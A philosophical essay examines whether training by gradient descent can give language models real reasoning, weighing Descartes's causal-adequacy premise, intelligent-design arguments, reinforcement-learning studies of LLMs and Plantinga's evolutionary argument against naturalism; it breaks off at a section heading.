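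| Form | Verdict on the network that ends at w = 3 |
|---|---|
| Strong | Violated: neither the update rule nor the starting value of 0 has the property of multiplying by 3 |
| Total-cause | Satisfied: the input, the right answer and the rule together determine the 3 |
| Explanatory | Satisfied: gradient descent regularly finds the lowest point of a simple error curve |

Descartes's wording is closer to the total-cause form than to the strong one. He wrote of the "total" cause, and when he restated the premise as an axiom, he applied it to a thing's "first and adequate cause". He did reject the suggestion that several partial causes had each supplied one part of his idea of God. He argued that the unity of God's perfections is itself one of those perfections, so separate causes could not have supplied it. This argument is specific to God and leaves open whether separate causes can combine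 to produce other things.

A defender could try to extend the premise to understanding. Grasping a proof involves seeing how its parts fit together, and causes that each supply one part might never supply that overall arrangement. This is a reasonable worry about a system that has only memorised separate facts, but it is too strong as a general principle, because the gears in Pascal's calculator also have to fit together before the machine can add, and no single gear contains their arrangement.

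The total-cause form is the hardest to deny, but it implies very little. Leaving chance aside, the effect would not have happened if all the causes together had not been sufficient. Descartes thought that the causes must also contain the effect's perfections, so his argument again relies on eminent containment, for which there is no test.

The explanatory form comes from Stephen Meyer, a philosopher of science and a leading advocate of intelligent design. In *Signature in the Cell* (2009), he uses "causal adequacy" as a criterion for explaining events in the distant past. He draws on the geologist Charles Lyell, who explained changes in the Earth's surface by "causes now in operation". Meyer argues that in all human experience, large amounts of functional information, such as the text of books and computer code, come from minds. He concludes that a mind is the best explanation of the information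 in the first living cells.

Lyell's advice is sensible, but Meyer's inference from it is weak. All the minds people have experience of belong to animals with brains, and those animals could not exist without DNA. The same uniform experience therefore equally supports the claim that minds come after DNA. Meyer's argument also requires that there be no other adequate cause, but biologists may just not have found one yet. Applied strictly, his criterion would make it impossible to discover a new kind of cause. The astronomer Arthur Eddington correctly suggested in 1920 that stars turn hydrogen into helium, before anybody had observed nuclear fusion in a laboratory.

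Unlike the verdicts of the other two forms, the verdict of the explanatory form can change as evidence accumulates. Nobody in 1950 had seen gradient descent produce a system that could solve a mathematical problem, but engineers have now seen it many times. A critic can still say that these systems don't really reason, but that is a disagreement about what the effect is, and a rule about causes cannot settle it. A follower of Meyer might instead say that the engineers, who have minds, are the true cause. That would also satisfy the criterion, and it would give no reason to doubt that the model reasons.

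### The argument against gradient descent

No published work seems to apply Descartes's premise by name to gradient descent. The argument is easy enough to reconstruct, though, from his premise and Locke's claim about unthinking matter:

1. A cause must have whatever it gives its effect.
2. Gradient descent has no understanding.
3. Gradient descent is the cause of a trained model's abilities.
4. Reliable reasoning requires understanding.
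5. So gradient descent cannot give a model understanding (from 1 and 2).
6. So a trained model has no understanding (from 3 and 5).
7. So a trained model cannot reason reliably (from 4 and 6).

The argument is valid only if premise 1 means that a cause must itself have the property it gives, and premise 3 means that gradient descent is the whole cause. If gradient descent were only part of the cause, the model could have got its understanding from something else.

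**Premise 2** is the safest. The update rule responds only to slopes, and nothing in it represents why an answer is correct. However, each update involves running the current model, and in reinforcement learning the model's own attempts determine what the update strengthens. If a half-trained model already understood a little, that understanding would be among the causes of the next version. But this could not explain how understanding first arose, so a defender of the argument can reasonably keep the premise.

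Premise 1 fails in its strong form even for very simple properties. In the one-parameter example, an update moves w from 2.4 to 2.88, which raises the network's output from 4.8 to 5.76. The right answer is 6, so the output is now within 0.3 of it. The earlier network lacked this property, and a rule for changing numbers can't have it.

A defender might answer that accuracy is only a relation between an output and a correct answer, and that the premise was always about real perfections such as life and intelligence. This restores the premise, but the defender then needs a list of perfections, a reason to think that understanding is on it, and a reason to think that understanding doesn't itself consist partly of relations like accuracy. Without these, restricting the premise to real perfections looks like a way of excluding the counterexamples.

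The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) argues for Aquinas's version of the premise and supplies some of what is missing. He ranks perfections by how cognitively impressive they are and connects this ranking with how good they are. He also relies on the thesis that anyone who understands a cause thereby understands its effect, which he finds plausible on Aquinas's conception of causation. If this is true, a cause must be at least as rich, in some sense, as what it produces.

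Gradient descent is an awkward case for this thesis. Engineers completely understand the one-line update rule, but they usually don't know how the resulting network solves a problem. Pruss could reply that the rule is only part of the cause, and that a person who understood the data, the architecture and everything else would also understand the model. That may be right, but a person with all of that information could calculate every parameter, step by step, and still not know how the finished network works. To save the thesis, Pruss would need "understanding the cause" to mean more than knowing everything that determines the effect. The thesis may then be true, but it becomes difficult to tell whether any given cause meets the condition.

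**Premise 3** is false if it means that gradient descent is the whole cause. Changing the right answer in the example from 6 to 10 makes the same update rule lead to w = 5 instead of w = 3, so the difference must come from the data. A large model has many more causes, including human text, a designed architecture and the checks that determine which attempts earn a reward. How much each contributes is a separate question, but the argument fails if any of them could supply understanding.

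The defender can try to repair premise 3 by letting "gradient descent" stand for the entire training process. This wide definition makes premise 3 true but premise 2 doubtful. The entire process includes people who understand a great deal and text in which they wrote down their reasons, so it is no longer obvious that the cause as a whole lacks understanding. A narrow definition keeps premise 2 true but makes premise 3 false, so no single definition seems to make both premises true.

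One possible reply is that text records understanding but doesn't have any. This would matter on the strong form of the premise, because the text and the rule are the immediate causes and neither has understanding. But then a textbook couldn't help give a student understanding either, unless the student's mind supplied all of it. Some philosophers would accept that, but they would have to explain why a mind can turn marks on paper into understanding and a network in training can't. The causal-adequacy premise does not explain this difference.

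Premise 4 is ambiguous. If "reliable reasoning" means only reliable output, the premise is false, because a pocket calculator produces reliable output. If it means drawing a conclusion because one grasps the reasons for it, the premise may well be true, but the argument's conclusion is then much weaker. It would show that trained models don't reason in this second sense, but would leave open how often their conclusions are true. C. S. Lewis argues that beliefs with purely non-rational causes are not rational inferences. His argument concerns the second sense and needs separate treatment.

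The ambiguity matters in practice. A company deciding whether to rely on a model's proofs cares about the share that are correct. An argument that the model lacks understanding might make the company more cautious about unfamiliar problems, since a system that doesn't grasp why a method works may not notice when the method fails. But that is a prediction about performance, which engineers can test.

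### What the same argument does to human reason

Natural selection, like gradient descent, has no understanding. Substituting "natural selection" for "gradient descent" and "human being" for "trained model" therefore leads to the conclusion that human beings cannot reason reliably. Anyone who accepts this conclusion can no longer justify trusting the reasoning that led to it.

Some defenders of the premise accept the parallel and reject evolution. *Thomas Aquinas on the Proportionate Causes of Living Species* (2020) reports that the priest Michael Chaberek considers several of Aquinas's principles, including "no effect can exceed the power of its cause", incompatible with the evolution of new kinds of living things. This position is consistent, but the fossil and genetic evidence for common descent is much stronger than the case for the metaphysical principle.

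Others accept that the body evolved and add a separate cause for the mind. Descartes said that his parents had not produced him as a thinking thing and had only implanted certain dispositions in matter. In the encyclical *Humani Generis* (1950), Pope Pius XII allowed Catholics to discuss whether the human body evolved, but maintained that God creates each soul directly. On this view natural selection did not cause reason, so premise 3 of the parallel argument is false. Defenders of this view can keep the premise about causes because they have added a cause that has understanding.

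This addition does not obviously help against trained models. That God gives souls to human beings and not to computers is a further doctrine, which doesn't follow from the principle that a cause must have what it gives. Locke saw that a God who can create thinking souls could presumably also give thought to other matter. A believer may have good theological reasons to think this hasn't happened, but those reasons concern God's intentions.

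A third group treats evolution as God's instrument. Aquinas pointed out that a carpenter's tool can help make a couch even though the design is in the carpenter's mind, not in the tool. Similarly, God could use natural selection to produce reasoning beings. This view gives up the strong form of the premise, because the immediate cause no longer needs the property it helps to produce. Engineers could then use gradient descent as their instrument in much the same way.

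The carpenter knows what the couch will look like, and an all-knowing God would know every result of evolution in advance, whereas engineers don't have in mind the finished network or the proofs it will later write. If the user of an instrument must already have the complete result in mind, gradient descent is the wrong kind of instrument. But a plant breeder uses a cross to get a flower without knowing exactly which flower will result. Believers who hold that God sustains and directs all natural causes must also include the computers in a data centre among those causes. On that view, the total cause of a trained model contains at least as much understanding as the total cause of a human being.

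People who think natural processes fully explain human reason cannot add any of these causes. If they also think humans reason, they must reject the strong form of the premise, and they cannot then apply it to machines. They can still doubt whether evolution or gradient-based optimisation tends to produce reliable thinkers, a question Plantinga raises about evolution. That doubt is about probabilities and does not depend on the causal-adequacy premise.

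## Where a trained model's reasoning ability comes from

The total-cause form of the causal-adequacy premise requires only that all of a model's causes together be enough to produce whatever reasoning it does. Someone who thinks models reason can accept this, but should then be able to say what the causes are, since gradient descent alone looks inadequate. A full list makes it possible to ask what each cause contributes, and whether training adds anything the other causes did not already contain.

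### What goes into a model

People wrote most of the text used in pretraining, and much of it records reasoning, such as proofs, worked solutions and corrections of other people's mistakes. A network can also learn things that the text never states, much as the 2 and the 6 determined the 3 in the one-parameter example. Training on thousands of correct sums from web pages favours parameter settings that carry digits properly, even if no page explains how to carry.

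Engineers choose the architecture, which limits what the network can compute and makes some patterns easier to learn. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each position can draw on every earlier one, so a model can use the premises while generating the conclusion. Engineers also choose the training objective, which determines what counts as an improvement. For reinforcement learning, they collect problems and write answer keys, unit tests (short programs that test other programs) and proof checkers. Unlike a collection of existing text, a proof checker can check whether a new proof is valid, even if it can't find proofs itself.

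Gradient-based optimisation finds the parameter values, which no engineer could write by hand. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) attributes new abilities to rewards, search, interaction and new information working together, rather than to reinforcement learning alone. This seems right, since none of these causes would achieve much without the others. Researchers can still find out what one cause contributes by changing it and keeping the rest fixed.

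### Whether search can add information

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, averaged over all possible problems, every search method that never repeats a guess performs equally well. This is one of the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert had already proved a similar result about learning, which a small example illustrates. Suppose a learner must answer yes or no for each input of three binary digits. There are 8 such inputs, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the learner has seen the right answers for six inputs, four rules fit those answers, one for each way of answering the remaining two. Averaged over these four rules, any guess gets one of the two answers right, so neither gradient descent nor a human expert can do better than a coin flip here.

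The usual explanation for why people can learn from examples despite this result is that the average gives every rule the same weight, and almost all rules have no pattern. With twenty binary digits instead of three, fewer than one rule in 2 to the power of a million has a description shorter than 1,000 bits. The problems people care about are nothing like a random draw from that collection. In arithmetic, the same rule for carrying applies in every column, and in physics, similar situations usually turn out similarly. A method that favours simple patterns can do much better than chance on such problems. In exchange, it does worse on others, but hardly anyone needs to solve those.

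Dembski (1997), a leading advocate of intelligent design, argues in *Intelligent Design as a Theory of Information* that natural causes can pass on large amounts of specified information but can never originate it. He calls this stronger claim the Law of Conservation of Information. He measures the information in an event as the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a particular sequence of five coin tosses carries five bits. The information is specified if the event also fits an independent pattern, as when an archer hits a target that was already on the wall.

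His argument covers deterministic processes, chance and combinations of the two. The information in A and B together is the information in A plus whatever B adds once A is known. If A determines B, B adds nothing, so a deterministic program creates no information. Chance can produce something improbable or something that fits a simple pattern, but in his view it can't produce something that is both highly improbable and specified. Trial and error only alternates between chance and determinism, so he concludes that it can't produce such a thing either.

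The last step looks wrong, because many small gains can add up. For example, a lock might have a combination of 100 binary digits and a display that shows how many are correct. Someone who flips one digit at a time, and undoes each flip that lowers the count, opens the lock after trying at most 100 flips, even though each flip gains at most one bit. Someone guessing blindly would face about 10³⁰ combinations.

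Dembski could answer that the information was in the lock all along, and he would be right about the lock. He makes a similar argument about evolution in a later book, *No Free Lunch*. Wein (2002), in *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates*, summarises it as the claim that undirected evolution could have worked only if a designer had fine-tuned what counts as fitness or inserted the information at the start. Wein accepts the no-free-lunch theorems but denies that they apply to biological evolution. He says this leaves only the old argument that someone must have fine-tuned the initial conditions of the universe and the Earth.

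For trained models, much depends on how their answers are checked. An answer key contains the answers, as the lock does, while a proof checker contains only rules. The axioms and rules determine which proofs are valid, so by Dembski's measure a program that finds a valid proof adds zero bits. But the same is true of a mathematician, because her theorem followed from the axioms before she proved it. Either mathematicians produce no information when they prove theorems, or the measure leaves out what a search supplies, which is the difference between what the axioms determine and what somebody has found.

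Wein also reports that Dembski accepts that a computer's output can show design but credits the design to the computer's maker. Like Meyer's criterion, this view gives no reason to doubt that a trained model reasons.

### Games and language

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules, without any records of human games. It started with random parameters and played against itself. Before each move, it looked ahead through possible continuations, guided by a network that estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. Gradient descent then adjusted the network to predict the moves the look-ahead had favoured and the side that had actually won. A better network improved the look-ahead, which provided better moves to learn from. AlphaZero beat leading programs in all three games.

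People supplied the rules of Go, the network's design and the look-ahead procedure, but not the strategies, and the engineers could not have played nearly as well themselves. The rules contained good play only in the sense that axioms contain theorems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that reinforcement learning for large language models (LLMs) differs from reinforcement learning for games. A language model has vastly more possible outputs, and its reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model instead of from scratch. The first difference largely explains the second. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of only 20 tokens, so a model with random parameters would practically never write a passing solution. In Go, two random players can still finish a game and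 one of them wins, so training has wins to learn from at the start.

The "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) refers to training without the usual examples of good answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, rewarding correct answers, and the model became much better at mathematics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the resulting reasoning behaviours as arising spontaneously instead of being programmed in advance. This is true of the reinforcement learning stage, but Yue and colleagues cite several studies that found reflective behaviour, such as models checking their own work, in the pretrained models too. R1-Zero therefore began reinforcement learning with a large head start, unlike AlphaZero.

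### Many attempts

Researchers measure what reinforcement learning adds to that head start using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the check. Pass@1 is the ordinary score for a single attempt, while pass@256 is a rough measure of how many problems a model can solve at all. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts.

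Yue and colleagues tested base models, and the same models after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it at several points during training, using two sets of mathematical problems.

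| Training steps | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.5% | 96.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 74.4% | 97.2% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 450 | 76.3% | 95.4% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@256. Suppose it raises the model's chance of solving one problem from 20% to 90%, and lowers its chance of solving another from 1% to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from about 10% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

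With so many attempts, lucky guesses are a serious worry. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had answered. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one correct chain of thought for five of the six. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. This evidence is reasonably good, though six problems is a small sample.

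Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. Such a claim needs a limit on the number of attempts, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, and with enough attempts even random tokens would produce every proof. Without a limit, saying that the base model already contained the solution would be as uninformative as saying that the sun contains frogs eminently. They make their claim testable by limiting it to numbers of attempts that are practical today.

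Even if they are right, reinforcement learning makes a model's output much more reliable. On MATH500, the share of correct single attempts rose from about a third to three quarters. Someone could instead ask the base model 256 times and keep a correct answer, but only if they could check the answers automatically.

### Why some problems teach nothing

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model makes. Training may weight each attempt by its score minus the average score for a group of attempts at the same problem. If all eight attempts in a group fail, each gets a weight of 0, so the problem has no effect on the update. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about one group of eight in thirteen contains a success. If the chance is 0.01%, about one in 1,250 does.

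Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this by adding a small amount of text to the training. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that the current model rarely or never solved, trained it on a teacher model's worked solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues had also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised pass@k at every k they tested. Both results suggest that text can supply methods a model would be unlikely to find by itself.

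Text isn't always necessary, however. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports experiments in an artificial world where a model had to learn to switch after its own failures. The outcome depended on how many groups of attempts could be expected to include a success with the new action. Below a threshold, training strengthened the model's old habits, and above it the model learned the new action and applied it to other rules. For example, if each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, about eight of 10,000 groups of eight attempts would include a success, but if the chance were 1 in a million, probably none would. The experiments cover only one kind of new behaviour, but they suggest that whether reinforcement learning discovers anything depends on the number of attempts as well as the method.

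### Recombining old skills

Other replies to Yue and colleagues use artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what a model has already learned. Yuan et al. (2026), in *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))*, first taught a model what individual functions do to a string of letters. For example, if one function reversed the string and another doubled each letter, applying both to "abc" would give "ccbbaa". After reinforcement learning on combinations of functions, the model could handle combinations it had not seen, including longer ones. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already had the basic skills for that task. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced neither the ability to handle new combinations nor the transfer to a different task.

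The training problems have to require combining skills, though. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a blog post about the same work, adds that a model trained by reinforcement learning on single functions did not learn to combine them. This may explain why, in *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed at problems that needed both, even though they often scored above 69% on each skill. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, while training on single skills might not be enough for combined tasks. Difficulty matters too, since *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining. People usually choose the problems,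 so their understanding can affect the result in this way as well.

Researchers disagree about whether a trained model's reasoning goes beyond recombining what it has already learned. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic with scrambled symbols. Some problems asked for the result of several operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. One version of the model was trained only on forward solutions, another only on backward ones, and a third on a random mixture. All three scored about 80% on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%, while the mixed version exceeded 95%. The mixed version did better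 mainly because it had learned which method suited which problem, and no new method appeared.

By contrast, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report new steps in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a model on an invented language in which, for instance, "ae" may be replaced by "c", and "bc" by "a". They then rewarded it only for reaching a target letter in the right format. The model began to replace "bae" directly with "a", which validly combines two permitted steps but had never appeared as a single step in pretraining. The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts per problem, whereas the rewarded model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

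Training the model only on its own successful attempts produced many invalid shortcuts, because a successful attempt can include a bad step, which the model then copies. Reinforcement learning also discourages steps that are common in failed attempts, so the model learned from its failures too, even though the reward did not indicate which step was wrong.

The hard problems were hard because the ordinary step-by-step solution didn't fit within the 256-token limit, so the base model might have solved more of them with a higher limit. The shortcuts may therefore be only a quicker way of using abilities the model already had. But mathematicians do much the same when they prove a lemma and then cite it in one line, and most people would call that an advance.

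### Longer training and self-made problems

These experiments used simplified tasks, and the evidence from ordinary mathematics is less encouraging. ProRL (2025) trained a language model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. Abdulsalam and colleagues report its claim that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on unfinished pretrained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32. However, 32 attempts may be too few to show what a base model could do with hundreds.

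Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. He separated three sources of improvement:

- finishing an answer within the token limit;
- being right more often once finished;
- solving problems on which the starting model had finished all eight attempts and got all eight wrong.

The last source added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. The later ProRL model's whole gain on physics, at the limit used in its training, came from finishing in time. Yang's sample of 20 models is large enough to take seriously, but all of them started from models that could already write long chains of thought, often after distillation from stronger ones, so reinforcement learning may have had less left to add.

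A more radical approach removes human-written problems from the reinforcement learning stage. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model set its own programming tasks and used Python to check them. In some tasks, the model wrote a short program and an input, Python ran the program, and the model then had to predict the output. In others, it had to find a suitable input or write the program itself. The model's reward for setting a valid task was one minus its success rate at solving it, or zero if it always or never solved it. A task it solved in two out of eight attempts therefore earned a reward of 0.75. This training improved two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although all the tasks were in programming.

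The name "Absolute Zero" is slightly misleading, because the models had already been pretrained on human text. Stronger starting models gained more, with coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. People also created the Python language and chose the types of task. The experiment shows that a model can improve without human problems or answers once it has learned a great deal from human text, whereas AlphaZero learned without any human games.

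### What a defender of the premise can say

People who can reason wrote the training text, the problems and the checks, so the total-cause form of the premise allows a language model to reason. It doesn't imply that the model does, just as a pocket calculator doesn't understand arithmetic because its designers do.

The base model got its abilities from gradient descent on text, starting from random parameters, and the text contained no network that could use it. A defender might take the findings of Yue and colleagues as support for a stricter version of the premise, on which training can only pass on what a model already has, but would still have to explain how the base model acquired its abilities. The stricter version also fits badly with the shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed, which appeared neither in the pretraining data nor in the reward.

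A defender of the causal-adequacy premise could reply that training without human examples produces only skill, and that understanding has to come from people. AlphaZero would then not be a counterexample, because it may play Go superbly without understanding it. This reply is consistent, but the defender has to give up the claim that causes must contain whatever ability they produce. The defender also needs a way to distinguish understanding from skill that doesn't depend on where the ability came from.

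Human text can explain why a language model begins with such an advantage, but not how reasoning began, because there was no text until people wrote it. If natural causes alone produced the first human reasoners, the total cause of their reasoning contained no understanding. On that view, the explanation must lie in what natural selection favoured.

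## Whether selection for success favours true beliefs

Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, and false beliefs may help too. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Alvin Plantinga uses this doubt to argue against naturalism, which he takes to be the belief that there is no God or anything like God. He does not object to evolution itself, since God could have guided it to produce minds that find the truth. But he argues that anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism has reason to distrust all their beliefs, including naturalism. A similar doubt applies to gradient descent, which favours whatever lowers the loss.

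### Plantinga's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human cognitive faculties are reliable is either low or inscrutable, meaning that nobody can tell what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution, and sees this, has a defeater for the belief that their own faculties are reliable. A defeater is a reason to give a belief up.
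3. A defeater for that belief is also a defeater for everything those faculties lead them to believe.
4. Their belief in naturalism and evolution is one of those beliefs.
5. So nobody who sees all this can rationally accept naturalism together with evolution.

By "reliable", Plantinga means that the great bulk of the beliefs the faculties produce are true. To support premise 1, he imagines creatures much like us on another planet and lists four ways in which their beliefs might be related to their behaviour:

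- their beliefs don't cause their behaviour at all;
- their beliefs cause behaviour, but only through their physical properties, so that their content (what they claim about the world) makes no difference;
- the content makes a difference, but the creatures would be better off without beliefs;
- the content makes a difference, and the beliefs help.

If content makes no difference to behaviour, selection can't favour true content over false, so reliable faculties would be a matter of luck. Plantinga sets aside the possibility that beliefs are harmful as very unlikely. Even when beliefs help, he argues, they don't have to be true, because behaviour also depends on desires. In his example, a prehistoric hominid named Paul meets a hungry tiger. Paul will run if he thinks the tiger is dangerous and wants to live. But he will also run if he wants to pet the tiger and thinks running away is the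 best way to do so, or if he takes the tiger for the starting signal of a race.

Plantinga roughly estimates a 0.3 chance that content affects behaviour. He puts the chance of reliable faculties at a generous 0.9 if it does and 0.2 if it doesn't, so the overall probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. He calls a real calculation "laughable" and says that other estimates would give much the same result. But one alternative in his notes gives content an even chance of affecting behaviour, which raises the overall probability to 0.55 and makes reliable faculties more likely than not. The result therefore depends heavily on his view that content probably doesn't affect behaviour.

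### Whether content makes a difference

That view comes from a puzzle about materialism. If a belief is a structure of neurons, its electrical and chemical properties explain how it moves the muscles. The same structure would apparently have moved them in the same way with different content, so the content seems to play no part in causing the movement.

Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, reply that a belief's content can't be changed while everything else stays the same. If someone swaps the caps of the 3 and 4 keys on a calculator, the key now marked "4" still enters a 3. It represents 3 because of how it is wired to the rest of the machine. Likewise, a brain state that never makes anyone avoid snakes, however much they fear being bitten, is probably not the belief that snakes are dangerous.

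Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, argues that such links let selection favour true beliefs even if content causes nothing. Suppose some inner state regularly makes thirsty animals walk five miles south. That state is a good candidate for the belief that there is water five miles south, and a poor one for the belief that there is water to the north. These animals will find a drink if the water is there, and may die of thirst if it isn't. Selection acts only on the walking, but the survivors will mostly be those whose belief was true.

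Plantinga considers the related view that having a certain content is the same thing as having certain physical properties. He accepts that content would then affect behaviour, but says that whether the belief is true would still be irrelevant, because the same properties cause the same behaviour either way. He therefore gives each belief a 0.5 chance of being true. For a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three quarters are true is then less than 1 in 10⁵⁸.

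This reply has two weaknesses. First, the same behaviour doesn't have the same result everywhere. Walking south helps only where there is water to the south, which is also what makes the belief true. Second, the beliefs aren't independent. A creature forms most of them with a few faculties, such as sight and memory, so their errors tend to occur together. Suppose a creature's faculties are equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Each belief, taken alone, still has a 0.5 chance of being true, but the chance that at least three quarters of the 1,000 are true is now about one half.

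Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, identify a related mistake. Once we know that a set of beliefs produces adaptive behaviour, learning that the beliefs are true may not make it any more likely that they evolved. But true beliefs could still be more likely to evolve than false ones, because they could be more likely to produce adaptive behaviour. Similarly, barometer readings are a good guide to rain, even though a low reading adds no evidence of rain once we know that a storm is coming.

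### False beliefs that happen to work

Paul's odd beliefs save him from one tiger, but animals use the same beliefs again and again. Lemos (2003), in *A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology*, quotes an example from the philosopher Evan Fales. Freddy is carrying a heavy rock that he believes is light and soft. He meets a puff adder, believes that light, soft things kill adders, and drops the rock on it. His two errors cancel out and he survives. He then meets an angry warthog. He believes that dancing on something light deters warthogs, so he climbs onto his rock and dances, which does not protect him. Combining false beliefs gives roughly random results, so a creature that reasons from them is unlikely to stay lucky for long.

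Plantinga responds with an example of systematic error. In the version that Lemos quotes, a tribe believes that God created everything and can refer to things only with phrases such as "the tiger creature approaching me". On Bertrand Russell's analysis of such phrases, "The tiger creature approaching me is dangerous" implies that there is a tiger that God created. If there is no God, that sentence is false, and so are all the tribe's other beliefs. But its members still run away from tigers at the right moments, and their inferences work as well as anyone else's.

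The example shows that false beliefs can be harmless, but Plantinga needs it to show more. The tribe is right that a dangerous tiger is approaching and wrong only about who made it. This error survives because nothing the tribe's members do depends on it. If we count every belief with a false component as simply false, we overlook how accurate the tribe is about tigers.

Such beliefs may also never have been available. Fitelson and Sober point out that zebras didn't evolve machine guns, although machine guns would be very effective against lions. Selection can act only on variants that arise, and Plantinga gives no evidence that systems of false but harmless beliefs arose among our ancestors. Lemos suggests that early humans thought in terms like "that's dangerous" and "that's food", which were too simple to include any theology. That is plausible but hard to check, because fossils don't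 preserve what early humans believed.

Plantinga also points out that many organisms survive without any beliefs. A bacterium, for example, can respond to its surroundings through simple chemical mechanisms. Boudry and Vlerick agree, but they say this doesn't matter for animals whose behaviour does depend on beliefs. Similarly, a swallow needs working wings even though most animals do well without any.

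### Practical and remote beliefs

Human faculties are much more reliable on some topics than on others, which a single figure for their reliability doesn't show. Fitelson and Sober say it would not be surprising if evolution had made people good at judging practical matters and worse at philosophy, theology and theoretical science.

Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, defend practical beliefs more fully. They reject the contrast between tracking truth and tracking fitness. Some frogs signal by waving a leg, probably because they live beside noisy streams where calls are hard to hear. Leg-waving increases fitness by working in noise, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two it evolved for. They think getting things right is likewise how cognition increases fitness. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its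 oxygen, so it must be doing something useful, and they find it hard to see what the basic function of cognition could be except to track the truth.

A follower of Plantinga could argue instead that the brain's function is to control movement, which is also a specific job distinct from fitness. But moving well in a changing world requires information about it, and animals that store this information as beliefs will generally do better if the beliefs are accurate.

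Accuracy takes resources, though, and some mistakes are much worse than others. Lemos imagines birds that take every noise except birdsong as a sign of danger. If a needless flight uses 1 unit of a bird's energy and failing to flee from a predator does as much harm as losing 1,000 units, the bird should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000. Nearly all its flights could then be false alarms. A bird could behave this way while correctly believing that there is a small chance of a predator, so the example doesn't show that selection favours false beliefs. But if a bird's brain is too simple to represent small chances, a false belief in danger may be the least demanding way to keep it safe.

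Wilkins and Griffiths allow for such cases by saying that organisms track truth optimally if they get as much relevant truth as their resources allow, with no more error than that requires. This is a sensible account of what selection tends towards, but it doesn't guarantee that most of an animal's beliefs are true. An animal whose resources allowed it to get very little truth would still count as tracking it optimally.

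Griffiths and Wilkins call an argument that connects true belief with evolutionary success a "Milvian bridge", after the battle in 312 that Christians traditionally said Constantine won because his beliefs were true. They think there is a direct bridge for everyday beliefs about physical objects and their locations, but only an indirect one for science. Selection did not favour our ancestors for understanding quantum mechanics, but scientists can use everyday observation and reasoning, which selection did shape, to justify their methods and find errors in them. Griffiths and Wilkins find no bridge for religious beliefs.

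The indirect bridge depends on whether old abilities can be used on new subjects. Lemos argues that science and mathematics refine the same basic principles of inference that helped our ancestors survive. Fitelson and Sober more cautiously say that a simple rule of logic may be useful both for avoiding tigers and for doing quantum physics, but a device that is reliable where it evolved can be very unreliable in a new environment.

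A narrower version of Plantinga's argument still seems right. Natural selection gives us little reason to trust opinions about the ultimate nature of reality when no observation could correct them. Naturalism and theism are both opinions of this sort. A naturalist therefore can't defend naturalism by appealing to her ancestors' survival, and has to rely on other arguments, as a theist does. We have more reason to trust the belief that humans evolved, because fossils and genes could have counted against it.

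### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

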